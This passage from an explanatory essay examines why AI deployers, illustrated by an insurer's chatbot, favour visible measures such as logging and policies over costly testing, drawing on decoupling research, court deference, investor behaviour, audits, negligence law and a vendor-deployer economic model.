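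Much of the most relevant fieldwork also concerns companies that develop AI. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) used the idea of decoupling to study ethics programmes at technology companies, through 25 interviews with ethics workers and observation of industry workshops. The same kind of study may not be possible at an insurer that buys its model from a vendor, because the insurer may have no ethics workers to interview.

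MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* recounts that New York City published an AI action plan in October 2023, with principles such as accountability and a new post of algorithm management and policy officer. By early 2024, one of the city's chatbots was known to be giving small-business owners misleading advice about regulations. This may be a decoupling of policy from practice, but the plan was only a few months old, and new policies take time to work.

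### Faking it or muddling through

Symbolic policies are not always meant to mislead. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen found that intent in only some of the firms that had decoupled their policies from their practice. They studied corporate social responsibility, which covers matters like pollution, safety and working conditions, at 17 multinational companies, and interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives. They matched the companies by industry and size, so that each group contained at least one that acted on its policies and at least one that did so less consistently.

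The 17 companies had adopted nearly the same formal measures, so a survey of those measures would have been almost useless for telling them apart. All had an ethical code, a mission statement that mentioned benefits to society, and a published report on their social and environmental performance. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme whose members promise to behave responsibly. The one that had not joined was among the best at putting its policies into practice.

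Crilly and colleagues then looked for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure. Three companies that were faking it worked in industries where outsiders found it hard to see what companies did, and their executives saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. Their responsibility units were part of the communications or corporate relations department. One executive conceded that the company had won awards for its reputation but needed "to change our internal behavior".

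Three other companies were muddling through. Their managers disagreed about what the companies should do, as did outsiders, and each manager did what seemed sensible locally. Deception is an unlikely explanation because outsiders could see a good deal in these companies' industries. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought that even its head office didn't know enough about conditions there.

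The insurer could fail to evaluate its chatbot through confusion, without anyone trying to avoid the work. The board might decide that staff must test all AI before release. The IT department takes this to mean that the chatbot should not crash, the claims department assumes that IT has checked the answers about floods, and the lawyers assume that the vendor has. The surveys fit this explanation at least as well as they fit deceit, since many of Splunk's respondents had nobody clearly responsible for monitoring AI, and respondents from some hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models.

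Crilly and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that opacity leads to decoupling. Two of their companies sold food and drink, an industry where outsiders' ratings were consistently too generous. Managers at both disagreed about their company's responsibilities, but one only pretended to carry out its policies and the other did so. Crilly and colleagues found that executives at the second company, unlike those at the first, saw social responsibility as a source of business. Because outsiders couldn't tell good companies from bad ones, they were wary of all of them, and a company that wanted their cooperation had to earn their trust. An insurer that hopes to sell its chatbot to other insurers might test it thoroughly for the same reason.

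These patterns come from only 17 companies, so they are suggestive at best. The two combinations of conditions that led to decoupling accounted for only about 58% of the decoupling. One bank had the conditions for success but a mediocre record, apparently because it had adopted its policy later than the others, and its ratings later improved. New York's action plan may also have needed more time.

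### Predictions for AI deployers

The most obvious prediction is that visible measures will spread faster than tests where outsiders can't judge an AI system's outputs. Unfortunately, the explanation based on costs predicts much the same thing. An answer that customers can't judge is often one that the deployer can't judge cheaply either, so testing it is expensive. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where they disagree:

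| Case | If deployers mainly want legitimacy | If deployers mainly weigh cost and usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer can check outputs cheaply, but outsiders can't | Few tests | Many tests |
| No outsider knows that the AI system exists | Little monitoring | As much monitoring as for a public system |
| Testing becomes much cheaper | Few more tests that can stop a launch | Many more of them |
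| An independent body offers a free test and will publish the result | Most deployers refuse | Most accept if the result is useful to them |
| The deployer installed monitoring only after outsiders began to expect it | Staff seldom use the output | Staff use it about as much as early adopters do |

The last prediction has some support from outside AI. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research on long-term pay plans for chief executives. It found that companies that adopted the plans late, under pressure to conform, were less likely to put them into effect. But another study they cite found that early and late adopters alike hoped to gain both efficiency and legitimacy.

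Offering deployers a free test can separate cost from fear of exposure only if "cost" means the staff time and money that a test takes. A deployer might refuse the test for fear of lawsuits, and if "cost" includes lawsuits and every other harm from bad publicity, the two explanations become the same. A better experiment would offer some deployers a free test with a published result and others the same test with a private result. If far more accepted the private test, fear of exposure would be a large part of why deployers refuse testing.

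Some evidence already exists on the first case, and it supports the explanation based on costs. Hospitals can check a readmission model cheaply, but patients have no practical way to check it. Most US hospitals with predictive AI reported testing all or most of their models for accuracy. Meyer and Rowan themselves gave hospitals as an example of organisations that avoid information about results.

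The survey didn't ask what hospitals did with the results, so these evaluations may be ceremonies, which would be consistent with the theory. But if the theory treats a lack of tests as evidence that organisations minimise evaluation, and plenty of tests as evidence that they turn it into a ceremony, no survey of how much they test could count against it. The theory must also predict that deployers whose outputs the public can't judge will seldom delay or withdraw a system because of a bad test. If such deployers regularly did so, the theory would be wrong about them.

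Meyer and Rowan proposed experiments that would not rely on what organisations say about themselves. Managers would read descriptions of different environments, and researchers would see whether those given the most rule-bound ones became "inattentive to evaluation". Researchers could adapt this to AI by giving every manager the same chatbot and budget, and telling only half of them that regulators and investors expect a published AI policy. If that half spent less on testing the chatbot's answers, the result would support the institutional explanation, which the experiment could easily have contradicted.

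## How courts, investors and regulators reward visible measures

Under the institutional explanation, the insurer gains from a dashboard that nobody reads only if a regulator, customer or investor thinks better of the company for having it. Some of the best evidence on whether outsiders reward such measures comes from US employment law and the stock market.

### From vague law to accepted evidence

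The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed an influential account of how courts come to reward visible measures, based on US laws against workplace discrimination. These laws were often ambiguous and did not require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. Employment lawyers assured clients that these structures would protect them, and made the same argument in court. Judges gradually accepted the structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman calls this *legal endogeneity*, because the law gets part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

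Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on 1,024 opinions in federal discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They sorted the opinions in a legal database by date and took every fiftieth. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure. A judge "deferred" to a structure by treating it as evidence of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

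In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, for example, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's policy required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to trace deference over time. In trial courts, judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when the employee had little power, or when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's intentions. The institutional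 explanation would predict the greater deference on things nobody could observe.

In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with the average 43% chance, that is a drop to about 20%. Each structure that the judge had examined and found adequate was associated with a drop of about 70%, so employers did almost as well with an unexamined structure as with one found adequate.

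When judges did examine a structure, they found it inadequate nearly half the time. Employees' lawyers presumably challenged the weakest structures, so the unexamined ones may have been better on average, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them worked.

These results don't prove that deference caused employers to win. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then cite the policy as an extra reason. Krieger and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears among opinions by the same judge and is strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. But neither comparison fully accounts for the strength of the employee's case. The order of the judge's reasoning hardly matters to an employer deciding whether to write a policy, because the employer can see that companies with policies win.

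### Announcements that pleased investors

Investors have rewarded companies for adopting measures they did not use, even though investors have more money at stake than judges do. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied long-term incentive plans at more than 400 US corporations over ten years. These plans reward executives only if the company meets performance targets over several years. Many companies did not use the plans they adopted, but the stock market reacted favourably to adoption either way. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) reports that companies granted no shares in 54% of the plans.

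The 2001 study examined share buybacks, in which a company announces that it will buy some of its own shares. The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, companies had left about 57% of the shares in their earlier plans unbought. Companies were less likely to carry out a plan if the chief executive had a lot of power over the board, or if their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had not carried out theirs.

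On the day of an announcement, investors couldn't know which companies would follow through, so a similar reaction to both groups may show only that investors couldn't tell them apart. The stronger evidence is that investors kept reacting favourably for years, although Westphal and Zajac could tell from the companies' published statements which incentive plans had not been carried out. Westphal and Zajac suggest that a sceptical investor may still respond well to an announcement if other investors seem likely to. But they also mention one earlier study that found no significant market reaction to incentive plans.

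An unfinished buyback isn't necessarily a sham, either. The finance professor David Ikenberry says in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) that companies only rarely announce buybacks they never plan to pursue. Baker, Veit and Powell point out in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that it is illegal for a company to announce a larger buyback than it expects to make. A company might intend to buy its shares and then run short of cash. That explanation fits less well for the incentive plans, more than half of which never led to a single grant.

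### Auditors who check the controls

An audit could expose an empty policy, but only if the auditor examines the work the policy covers. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead. Cost and expertise are part of the reason. To judge the insurer's chatbot directly, an auditor would have to read perhaps 1,500 of its conversations with help from someone who understands flood cover. It is much easier to confirm that the insurer has a testing policy, a named person in charge of it and signed minutes of the meetings.

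It can be sensible for an auditor to check controls. If the insurer's own staff review 1,500 conversations a month and do it well, an auditor who confirms this learns more than one who reads 50 conversations. But the audit can mislead if the staff only fill in the form and the auditor assumes they have checked the answers.

Facebook's privacy audits show how rewarding visible measures can go wrong. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Facebook had to have an outside assessor review its privacy controls every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers found them effective from early 2015 to early 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. Despite the clean reports, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement.

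Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only as a ritual. They think this can be for the best, because an organisation that takes a bad measure seriously may damage its own work. Their example is an international development charity whose UK head office began counting beneficiaries to reassure donors. The Asian office dropped its small experimental projects for ones that produced large numbers, and built more toilets, with hardly any evidence that people's health improved. The charity's director for Asia said it was a success story "in the books" but "for us it's a failure".

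One charity can't show how common such silent expectations are. Ramoglou and colleagues also limit their argument to auditing and accounting practices that put numbers on an organisation's work, and exclude commitments to ethical principles. An AI safety test resembles both. A regulator that expected only a ritual wouldn't say so in its published guidance, so its response to a bad test result would be better evidence of what it wanted.

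### What outsiders ask of AI companies

Privacy law offers the closest parallel in technology to Edelman's account. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman argues that companies answer vague privacy laws with policies, privacy offices, impact assessments and training, and present these as compliance. Software companies sell tools that automate much of this paperwork, and so build their own reading of the law into the product. Something similar could happen with AI if deployers came to treat a vendor's dashboard as the definition of responsible monitoring. Waldman's evidence is mainly qualitative and, unlike Edelman's, doesn't include a count of court decisions.

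Organisations can already get a certificate for how they manage AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers their management systems, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Its controls include testing, monitoring and event logs, so a certified organisation can't simply ignore testing. But the organisation sets its own criteria for passing, and the standard has no maximum failure rate. Two insurers could both hold the certificate even if one's chatbot gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time and the other's did so 2% of the time. An auditor would check that each had a process for deciding what was acceptable, as Power's argument would lead one to expect.

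A large customer can ask a vendor for anything, but many buyers use standard questionnaires to save time. One of the best known, the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire for cloud software, consists mainly of yes-or-no questions about the vendor's controls. The Alliance now has a version for AI. If a buyer asks "Do you test for inaccurate answers?", almost any vendor can truthfully say yes. To learn more, the buyer would need to ask how many test questions the vendor used, how many the system got wrong and what the vendor changed as a result.

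The law can favour monitoring. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 will require deployers to monitor those systems and keep their logs for at least six months. The provider has the main duty to test the systems before release. A deployer that logs everything and leaves testing to its vendor may therefore be doing roughly what the law requires, rather than trying to impress anyone. This can't explain much of the gap in LangChain's survey, though, because most AI agents are unlikely to count as high-risk. The insurer's chatbot probably wouldn't either.

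Voluntary promises give outsiders even less information about what companies actually do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight commitments that 15 leading AI companies made in 2023, including one to make sure that products were safe before release. The first version, which seven companies signed in July, covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, so companies could sign and still release weaker models that were not covered. Using public disclosures, the study found large differences in how well companies kept their commitments, and a particularly poor record on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A low score could reflect secrecy as well as neglect, because a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the companies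 got credit for signing in either case.

In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) proposes that more AI regulation may leave organisations with less control over their systems. On this account, new rules lead to more committees and compliance roles, which split authority among people who can each advise but can't stop a launch, while the vendor controls the model. Frimpong offers this as a hypothesis, without data. Researchers could test it by comparing similar deployers before and after a new rule and recording whether anyone could still switch a system off.

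### Test results in court

A deployer may also fear that the written record of a bad test result will be used in court. That would be a reason to avoid testing even if no outsider rewarded monitoring.

The fear has a basis in US law. Each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, including internal test reports. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* concerned a car that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests helped show that the company had known of the danger. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

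Companies have asked courts to keep critical internal reviews confidential, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeal court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have many other reasons to do them. An insurer could ask its lawyers to commission the test, which might keep some of the report confidential. But this protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, and the lawyers may not want the engineers to circulate the findings.

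Congress has accepted the argument in at least one field, lending. Since 1996, lenders that test themselves for discrimination have been able to keep certain results out of court if they correct the problems they find. The protection is narrow, but the condition is a good one because lenders that find problems and don't correct them get no protection.

There is much less evidence that fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing. Ford, for example, ran its crash tests. The fear also doesn't explain why deployers are happy to keep logs. The insurer's logs contain all 200 bad answers it gives each month, and a customer's lawyer could demand those too. The best explanation I can see is that a test report proves the insurer knew about the bad answers, while unread logs prove only that it could have found out. If deployers reason this way, they should be especially reluctant to read their logs.

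Not knowing is a poor defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An insurer therefore can't defend skipping offline evaluation by pointing out that nearly half of LangChain's respondents did none.

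Hand later gave a rough formula for negligence. A failure to take a precaution is negligent if its cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose one in 200 of the insurer's 2,400 bad answers a year leaves a customer with an uninsured loss of $20,000. The expected harm is 12 losses, or $240,000 a year. If a $20,000 test would let the insurer prevent half of that harm, or $120,000, the insurer would struggle to justify skipping the test. Courts seldom set out the arithmetic this explicitly, but the reasoning is common in US negligence cases.

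In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence law to a chatbot that had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the passenger won without having to produce a test report showing that the airline knew of the error. A deployer that avoids testing may therefore escape punitive damages for ignoring a known danger and still have to pay for the harm.

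### A foothold for reformers

A measure that an organisation adopts for show may still help its staff. If the insurer's published policy promises a test before each release, a claims manager who wants to delay the launch can point to the policy instead of offering only an opinion.

Katherine Kellogg studied surgical residents at two US hospitals, which she called Advent and Bayshore, after a new limit on trainee doctors' working hours. Both hospitals introduced programmes to reduce the hours, and at both some staff wanted the change while others resisted it. The formal programmes gave reformers a chance but weren't enough by themselves, since the reformers succeeded at Advent and failed at Bayshore. Kellogg attributes the difference to places at Advent where reformers of different ranks could meet away from the surgeons who opposed them.

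A measure's effect also depends on its content. Krieger and colleagues cite research which found that plans with goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers when employers were accountable for meeting the goals. Diversity training and evaluations, which are at least as visible, had little effect.

Westphal and Zajac found that companies that adopted incentive plans without using them were less likely to make other reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's control over the board. The insurer's policy could have the same effect. Although a claims manager can cite it as a reason to test the chatbot, an executive can also cite it to the board as a reason to do nothing more.

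## Why testing pays a deployer less than logging

Even an insurer whose managers didn't care about appearances might log every conversation its chatbot has but hardly test the chatbot. Logging costs little, helps engineers immediately and doesn't delay a launch. Testing takes a lot of staff time before anyone benefits, and much of the benefit goes to customers, who never learn that testing prevented a wrong answer.

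### What the insurer pays and what it gains

Logging software comes ready-made, and it works before anyone has decided what a bad answer looks like. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how two developers at an AI start-up installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a model's inputs, outputs, delays and costs. They spent about 32 person-hours on it over two days, despite a configuration problem that delayed them on the first. If full records save an engineer two hours on each customer complaint, the start-up recovers the installation time after 16 complaints.

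A test is harder to start, because someone must first define failure. The insurer's staff would quickly agree that a false statement about flood cover is a failure, but they might argue for longer about a true answer that leaves out an important exception. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on language models, distinguishes three decisions that people often confuse: which quality to assess, how to measure it, and what score is good enough. In a survey of 27 AI product companies reported in *AlphaEval* (2026), seven had no explicit evaluation criteria.

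The insurer then needs questions with agreed answers. Suppose claims staff write 3,000 questions and spend five minutes on each, including agreeing on the answer. Grading each of the chatbot's replies takes them another two minutes. Writing then takes 250 hours and each round of grading takes 100. They should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, since a newer model isn't always better for the job. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests can fit one model so closely that an upgrade breaks the system, and that some teams keep an old model running for this reason. With four rounds of grading, the first year's testing takes 650 hours, about 20 times as long as installing the logs. At $30 an hour, it costs roughly $20,000.

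In the earlier example about negligence, a $20,000 test let the insurer prevent $120,000 of losses a year, but those losses fall on customers. If one in ten of the affected customers traced the loss to the chatbot and made the insurer pay, the test would save the insurer only $12,000. The insurer would break even only if one in six did. Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an *externality*. Because of this externality, the test can save the insurer and its customers six times its price in total and still lose the insurer money.

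The test can also hold up the launch. If the chatbot will save $40,000 a month in call-centre wages, a one-month delay costs the insurer twice as much as the test. Logging runs alongside the chatbot, so it doesn't delay the launch. A bad test result may also create legal risks.

This explanation works less well for small tests. At the same rates, 50 questions would take about six hours to write and grade, far less time than the start-up spent on its logs. Yet about 30% of LangChain's respondents did no evaluation. Some teams may skip small tests because they expect their chatbot to pass, and so expect to learn very little. But that confidence can be mistaken, and if the chatbot fails 10% of the time, 50 questions will almost certainly reveal at least one failure.

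### What one start-up did first

The start-up that installed Langfuse makes training and support software for industrial workplaces and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was its AI governance officer as well as a researcher. In November 2025 he ran a workshop with eight colleagues: three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. It lasted 90 minutes, the most time the company's leaders would spare.

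Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos drew 14 requirements from the EU AI Act. But the company's products don't count as high-risk, and its leaders were preparing for obligations that might never apply. Staff wrote down what they already did about each requirement, suggested actions, and plotted them by impact and effort.

The company was keen on logging because its engineers already needed a way to debug the AI and investigate errors that customers reported, often with incomplete descriptions. "Now we can trace exactly what happened," one engineer said after the installation. Some other requirements needed almost no work. For example, the company already told users that they were dealing with AI, and checking and documenting this took about two hours.

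Staff had a much lower opinion of paperwork for auditors. They classed technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact. The governance officer and three developers spent about eight hours diagramming the system's architecture, but the developers judged the benefit beyond compliance "negligible".

Staff preferred logging because it helped them with their own work. Effort alone can't explain the preference, since the diagrams took a quarter of the time that Langfuse did. That comparison slightly understates the effort of documentation, because the diagrams met only part of the requirement and someone would have to keep them up to date. But the logging didn't meet all the Act's requirements either. The Act requires certain high-risk systems to record which person used them, and the logging recorded only the customer organisation. Recording individuals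 would have meant changing the software's architecture and might have raised privacy problems, and the engineers could trace errors without it.

Although everyone wanted the tool, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day when the installation ran into trouble, because a longer delay might have made the company miss a delivery to a customer. In a survey after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product improvements for time and resources.

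The start-up provides less evidence about why companies neglect tests. Staff rated the group of requirements on performance evaluation high in both impact and effort, so they thought testing was hard but worthwhile. That group included logging, however, so the rating doesn't show that they thought testing was harder than logging. The company also already had an evaluation framework. Its first action on performance metrics was to document it, and it planned to add more tests based on customers' data.

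The staff did not dismiss verification in the sense used here, which is testing that could show the product to be unsafe. The engineers might have welcomed such tests. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe the unpopular requirements as "verification-oriented", but they mean documents that let outsiders check a company's work. They also argue that presentation matters. Staff engaged with documentation when they saw it as a way to understand and improve the system, but treated it as box-ticking when they saw it as evidence for someone else.

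This evidence comes from one small, unusual firm. It already held two international certificates, for information security and AI management, and its leaders had chosen to prepare early for the Act. Participants answered questions from a colleague whose job was to promote AI governance, and the researchers followed the results for only eight weeks. The certificates also suggest that the company's leaders cared about how outsiders saw it, even if the engineers who installed Langfuse did not.

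### Time, skills and careers

Larger companies report many of the same pressures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. People who check systems for bias or privacy problems often have to work to the product team's schedule, which leaves them time for only a superficial look. Managers often resist this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have the most trouble, because they are trying to survive and seldom have anyone whose main job is checking.

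More than 120 of the studies also found that people lacked the skills for the work. In one, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. In another, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. A test by such a team costs nearly as much as a good one and may be worse than no test, since it can make a bad system look safe.

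Few companies seem to treat testing as a specialist's job. In the *AlphaEval* survey, 19 of the 27 companies relied on developers who did the testing as a side task. Seventeen had low confidence that switching to a new version of a model improved their product. A study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, found that only about 36% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

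Caution may also harm an engineer's career. "We're rewarded for shipping the model," one practitioner told MIT Sloan Management Review, which interviewed more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. An engineer who skips a test gets credit for launching on time and may have changed jobs before a customer discovers any error the test would have caught. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe staff who avoid responsible-AI work because other projects have more resources.

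Employers can change these rewards. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now count good documentation of continuing model evaluation towards staff performance targets. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a Nordic energy company that added "impact awareness" to its data scientists' performance reviews, and a European telecommunications firm with an award for teams that make difficult ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model. It gives no figures on whether either company released fewer faulty systems afterwards.

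These findings rest mostly on what people said about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A manager who avoided a test for fear of the result might well tell a researcher that there was no time. Complaints about a lack of time and skill are so common that the shortages must be real, but the interviews can't show how many tests organisations would run without them. Most of the studies also cover older kinds of machine learning.

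### Relying on the vendor's tests

A deployer may also skip testing because it expects the vendor to have done it. This can be sensible, because a thousand companies that buy the same model would waste effort if they all repeated the same test for dangerous medical advice.

It is harder for a deployer to know which vendors deserve this trust. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports on a meeting about software supply chain security, where participants said organisations find it hard to choose third-party models they can trust. Teams often rely on agreements with the supplier and on internal checks. An agreement may help the insurer recover its losses, but it doesn't show that the chatbot answers questions about floods correctly. For most products in the AI Agent Index, the vendors published no internal safety results, so a deployer that relies on its vendor's tests may never have seen them.

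Even an excellent vendor may be unable to test what the deployer needs tested. Deng and colleagues point out that companies that develop models may lack data on how people use the applications, while companies that build the applications may know little about how the vendor designed the model. The insurer's vendor can measure how often its model invents facts in general, but it doesn't have the insurer's policy documents or a record of which clauses customers misread.

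Local conditions can make a large difference to how well a model works in hospitals. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model scored 0.63 on a standard measure of accuracy in an outside study, far below its advertised performance. The score means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model assigns the first a higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

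Many hospitals depend on vendors for predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals using it in 2025, 74% had models from their records vendor, 68% had models from other companies and 55% had developed some themselves. *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Fierce Healthcare's article on the *Health Affairs* study of 2023 data, reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had developed their own models than at those using their records vendor's. It was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins.

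Both findings fit the cost explanation. A hospital that can build a model has people who can test it, and a richer hospital can more easily pay such people. A hospital that builds its own model also has no vendor to test it on the hospital's behalf. But both findings come from comparing different hospitals, and those that build their own models may simply be more careful.

Scientific American reported that Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, told an advisory panel he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. In the same article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Yet most hospitals with predictive AI say they test their models for accuracy. Califf probably had a stricter standard in mind. A hospital can compare last year's risk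 scores with what happened to the patients and truthfully report a local test, even if it lacks the staff to keep checking the model as patients and treatments change.

### A model of the vendor and the deployer

Relying on the vendor is riskier if the vendor has little reason to make its product safe. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a vendor's incentive could be this weak even if everyone acts rationally.

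The model has two players, a vendor and a deployer, and a regulator whose rules are fixed in advance. The vendor moves first, choosing its product's auditability $t$ (how easily others can inspect it) and its mitigation $e$ (how much the vendor does to reduce harm). The deployer buys the product if $t$ reaches a minimum $\bar t$, which a certificate or a purchasing rule might set. It then chooses how much effort $m$ to put into searching for evidence of harm. Harm then occurs or doesn't, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is usable evidence.

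Without mitigation, the probability of harm is $\theta$. Mitigation reduces it to $q=\theta-e$, or to zero if $e$ is large enough. The probability that usable evidence emerges is

$$p = 1-\exp(-\alpha t-\beta m),$$

so it rises when the vendor is more open or the deployer searches harder. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each of these helps. If the deployer buys the product, the vendor's payoff is

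$$U_V = B-\tfrac12 k_t t^2-\tfrac12 k_e e^2-\lambda F\,q\,(p+\Delta).$$

Here $B$ is what the vendor gains from the sale. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, and the last is the penalty it should expect. The size of the penalty is $\lambda F$, and $\Delta$ is the extra exposure that comes from independent audits, which the vendor doesn't control. The deployer's payoff is

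$$U_D = V-I-\tfrac12 k_m m^2-\kappa\,q\left(1-\frac{\delta}{1+s}\,p\right).$$

The deployer gains $V$ from using the product and pays $I$ to integrate it, plus the cost of its search. If harm occurs, it loses $\kappa$, but with evidence it can recover part of that loss, $\delta/(1+s)$, from the vendor, where $s$ is the cost of switching to another vendor. When $s$ is high, the deployer can't credibly threaten to leave, so evidence is worth less to it and it searches less.

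The vendor makes the sale once its openness reaches the minimum $\bar t$. Further openness costs money, earns nothing, and raises the expected penalty by making evidence of harm more likely, so the vendor stops exactly at $\bar t$.

It still has some reason to reduce harm, because less harm means fewer penalties. It keeps improving the product until the cost of a little more mitigation, $k_e e$, equals the expected penalty that this would save:

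$$k_e e^*=\lambda F\,(H+\Delta),\qquad H=p+(1-p)\frac{\beta m}{1+\beta m}.$$

This holds until the vendor has removed all the harm. $H$ is slightly larger than $p$ because a safer product also gives the deployer less reason to search, which benefits the vendor. If penalties are small or evidence is scarce, the right-hand side is small and the vendor does little. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*, where the vendor fully meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

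In the worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 without mitigation, and the minimum $\bar t$ is 0.2. The other constants in the equations above, except $s$ and $\Delta$, are set to 1 where their size matters. Removing all the harm would be best for society.

| Setting | Switching cost $s$ | Independent audit $\Delta$ | Deployer's search $m$ | Mitigation $e$ | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
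| High switching costs | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Low switching costs | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Low switching costs and strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Lower switching costs reduce expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27 because the deployer searches more than three times as hard. Adding a strong independent audit reduces expected harm to zero, and the deployer stops searching because there is nothing left to find.

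The audit would have done this without any change in switching costs. In the example, harm disappears once $\Delta$ reaches about 0.42, whatever $s$ is. With free switching and no audit, expected harm would be about 0.21. The visible minimum does harm here only because it is so low. A minimum of about 0.92 would remove all the harm without an audit, because $t$ stands for real access to evidence. A rule that required only more paperwork would not have this effect.

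Burnat and Davidson use "monitoring" to mean the deployer's effort $m$, a costly search for evidence that the deployer could use against the vendor. Storing conversations in case an engineer needs them would hardly count. The search is closer to what this reference calls verification, so the model helps to explain why deployers do little verification, but not why they install so many dashboards.

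Burnat and Davidson stress that their numbers are illustrative. They did not estimate any of them from real companies, so an expected harm of 0.37 is not a forecast for any product. The direction of the effects is more interesting than their size, but it depends on debatable assumptions. In the model, a deployer benefits from evidence only by recovering money from the vendor. A real insurer could also act on the evidence by switching off the chatbot's answers about floods, even if changing vendor were hard. Being tied to one vendor might even make testing more valuable, since the insurer would have to live with the faults for longer.

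The model also makes the strong assumption that the deployer will buy any product that meets the minimum for auditability, even though it can see how much the vendor has done to reduce harm. If buyers paid more for safer products, vendors would have a reason to do more. Burnat and Davidson don't explain why buyers settle for a visible minimum. Institutional theory offers one possible reason, which is that a certificate may be enough to make the purchase look responsible. Their model therefore shows how a vendor could respond rationally to customers who care about appearances.

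They also warn that an audit can itself become proxy compliance. An auditor who depends on the vendor for access or fees may add very little to $\Delta$, even if the audit report looks impressive.

### Telling cost from legitimacy

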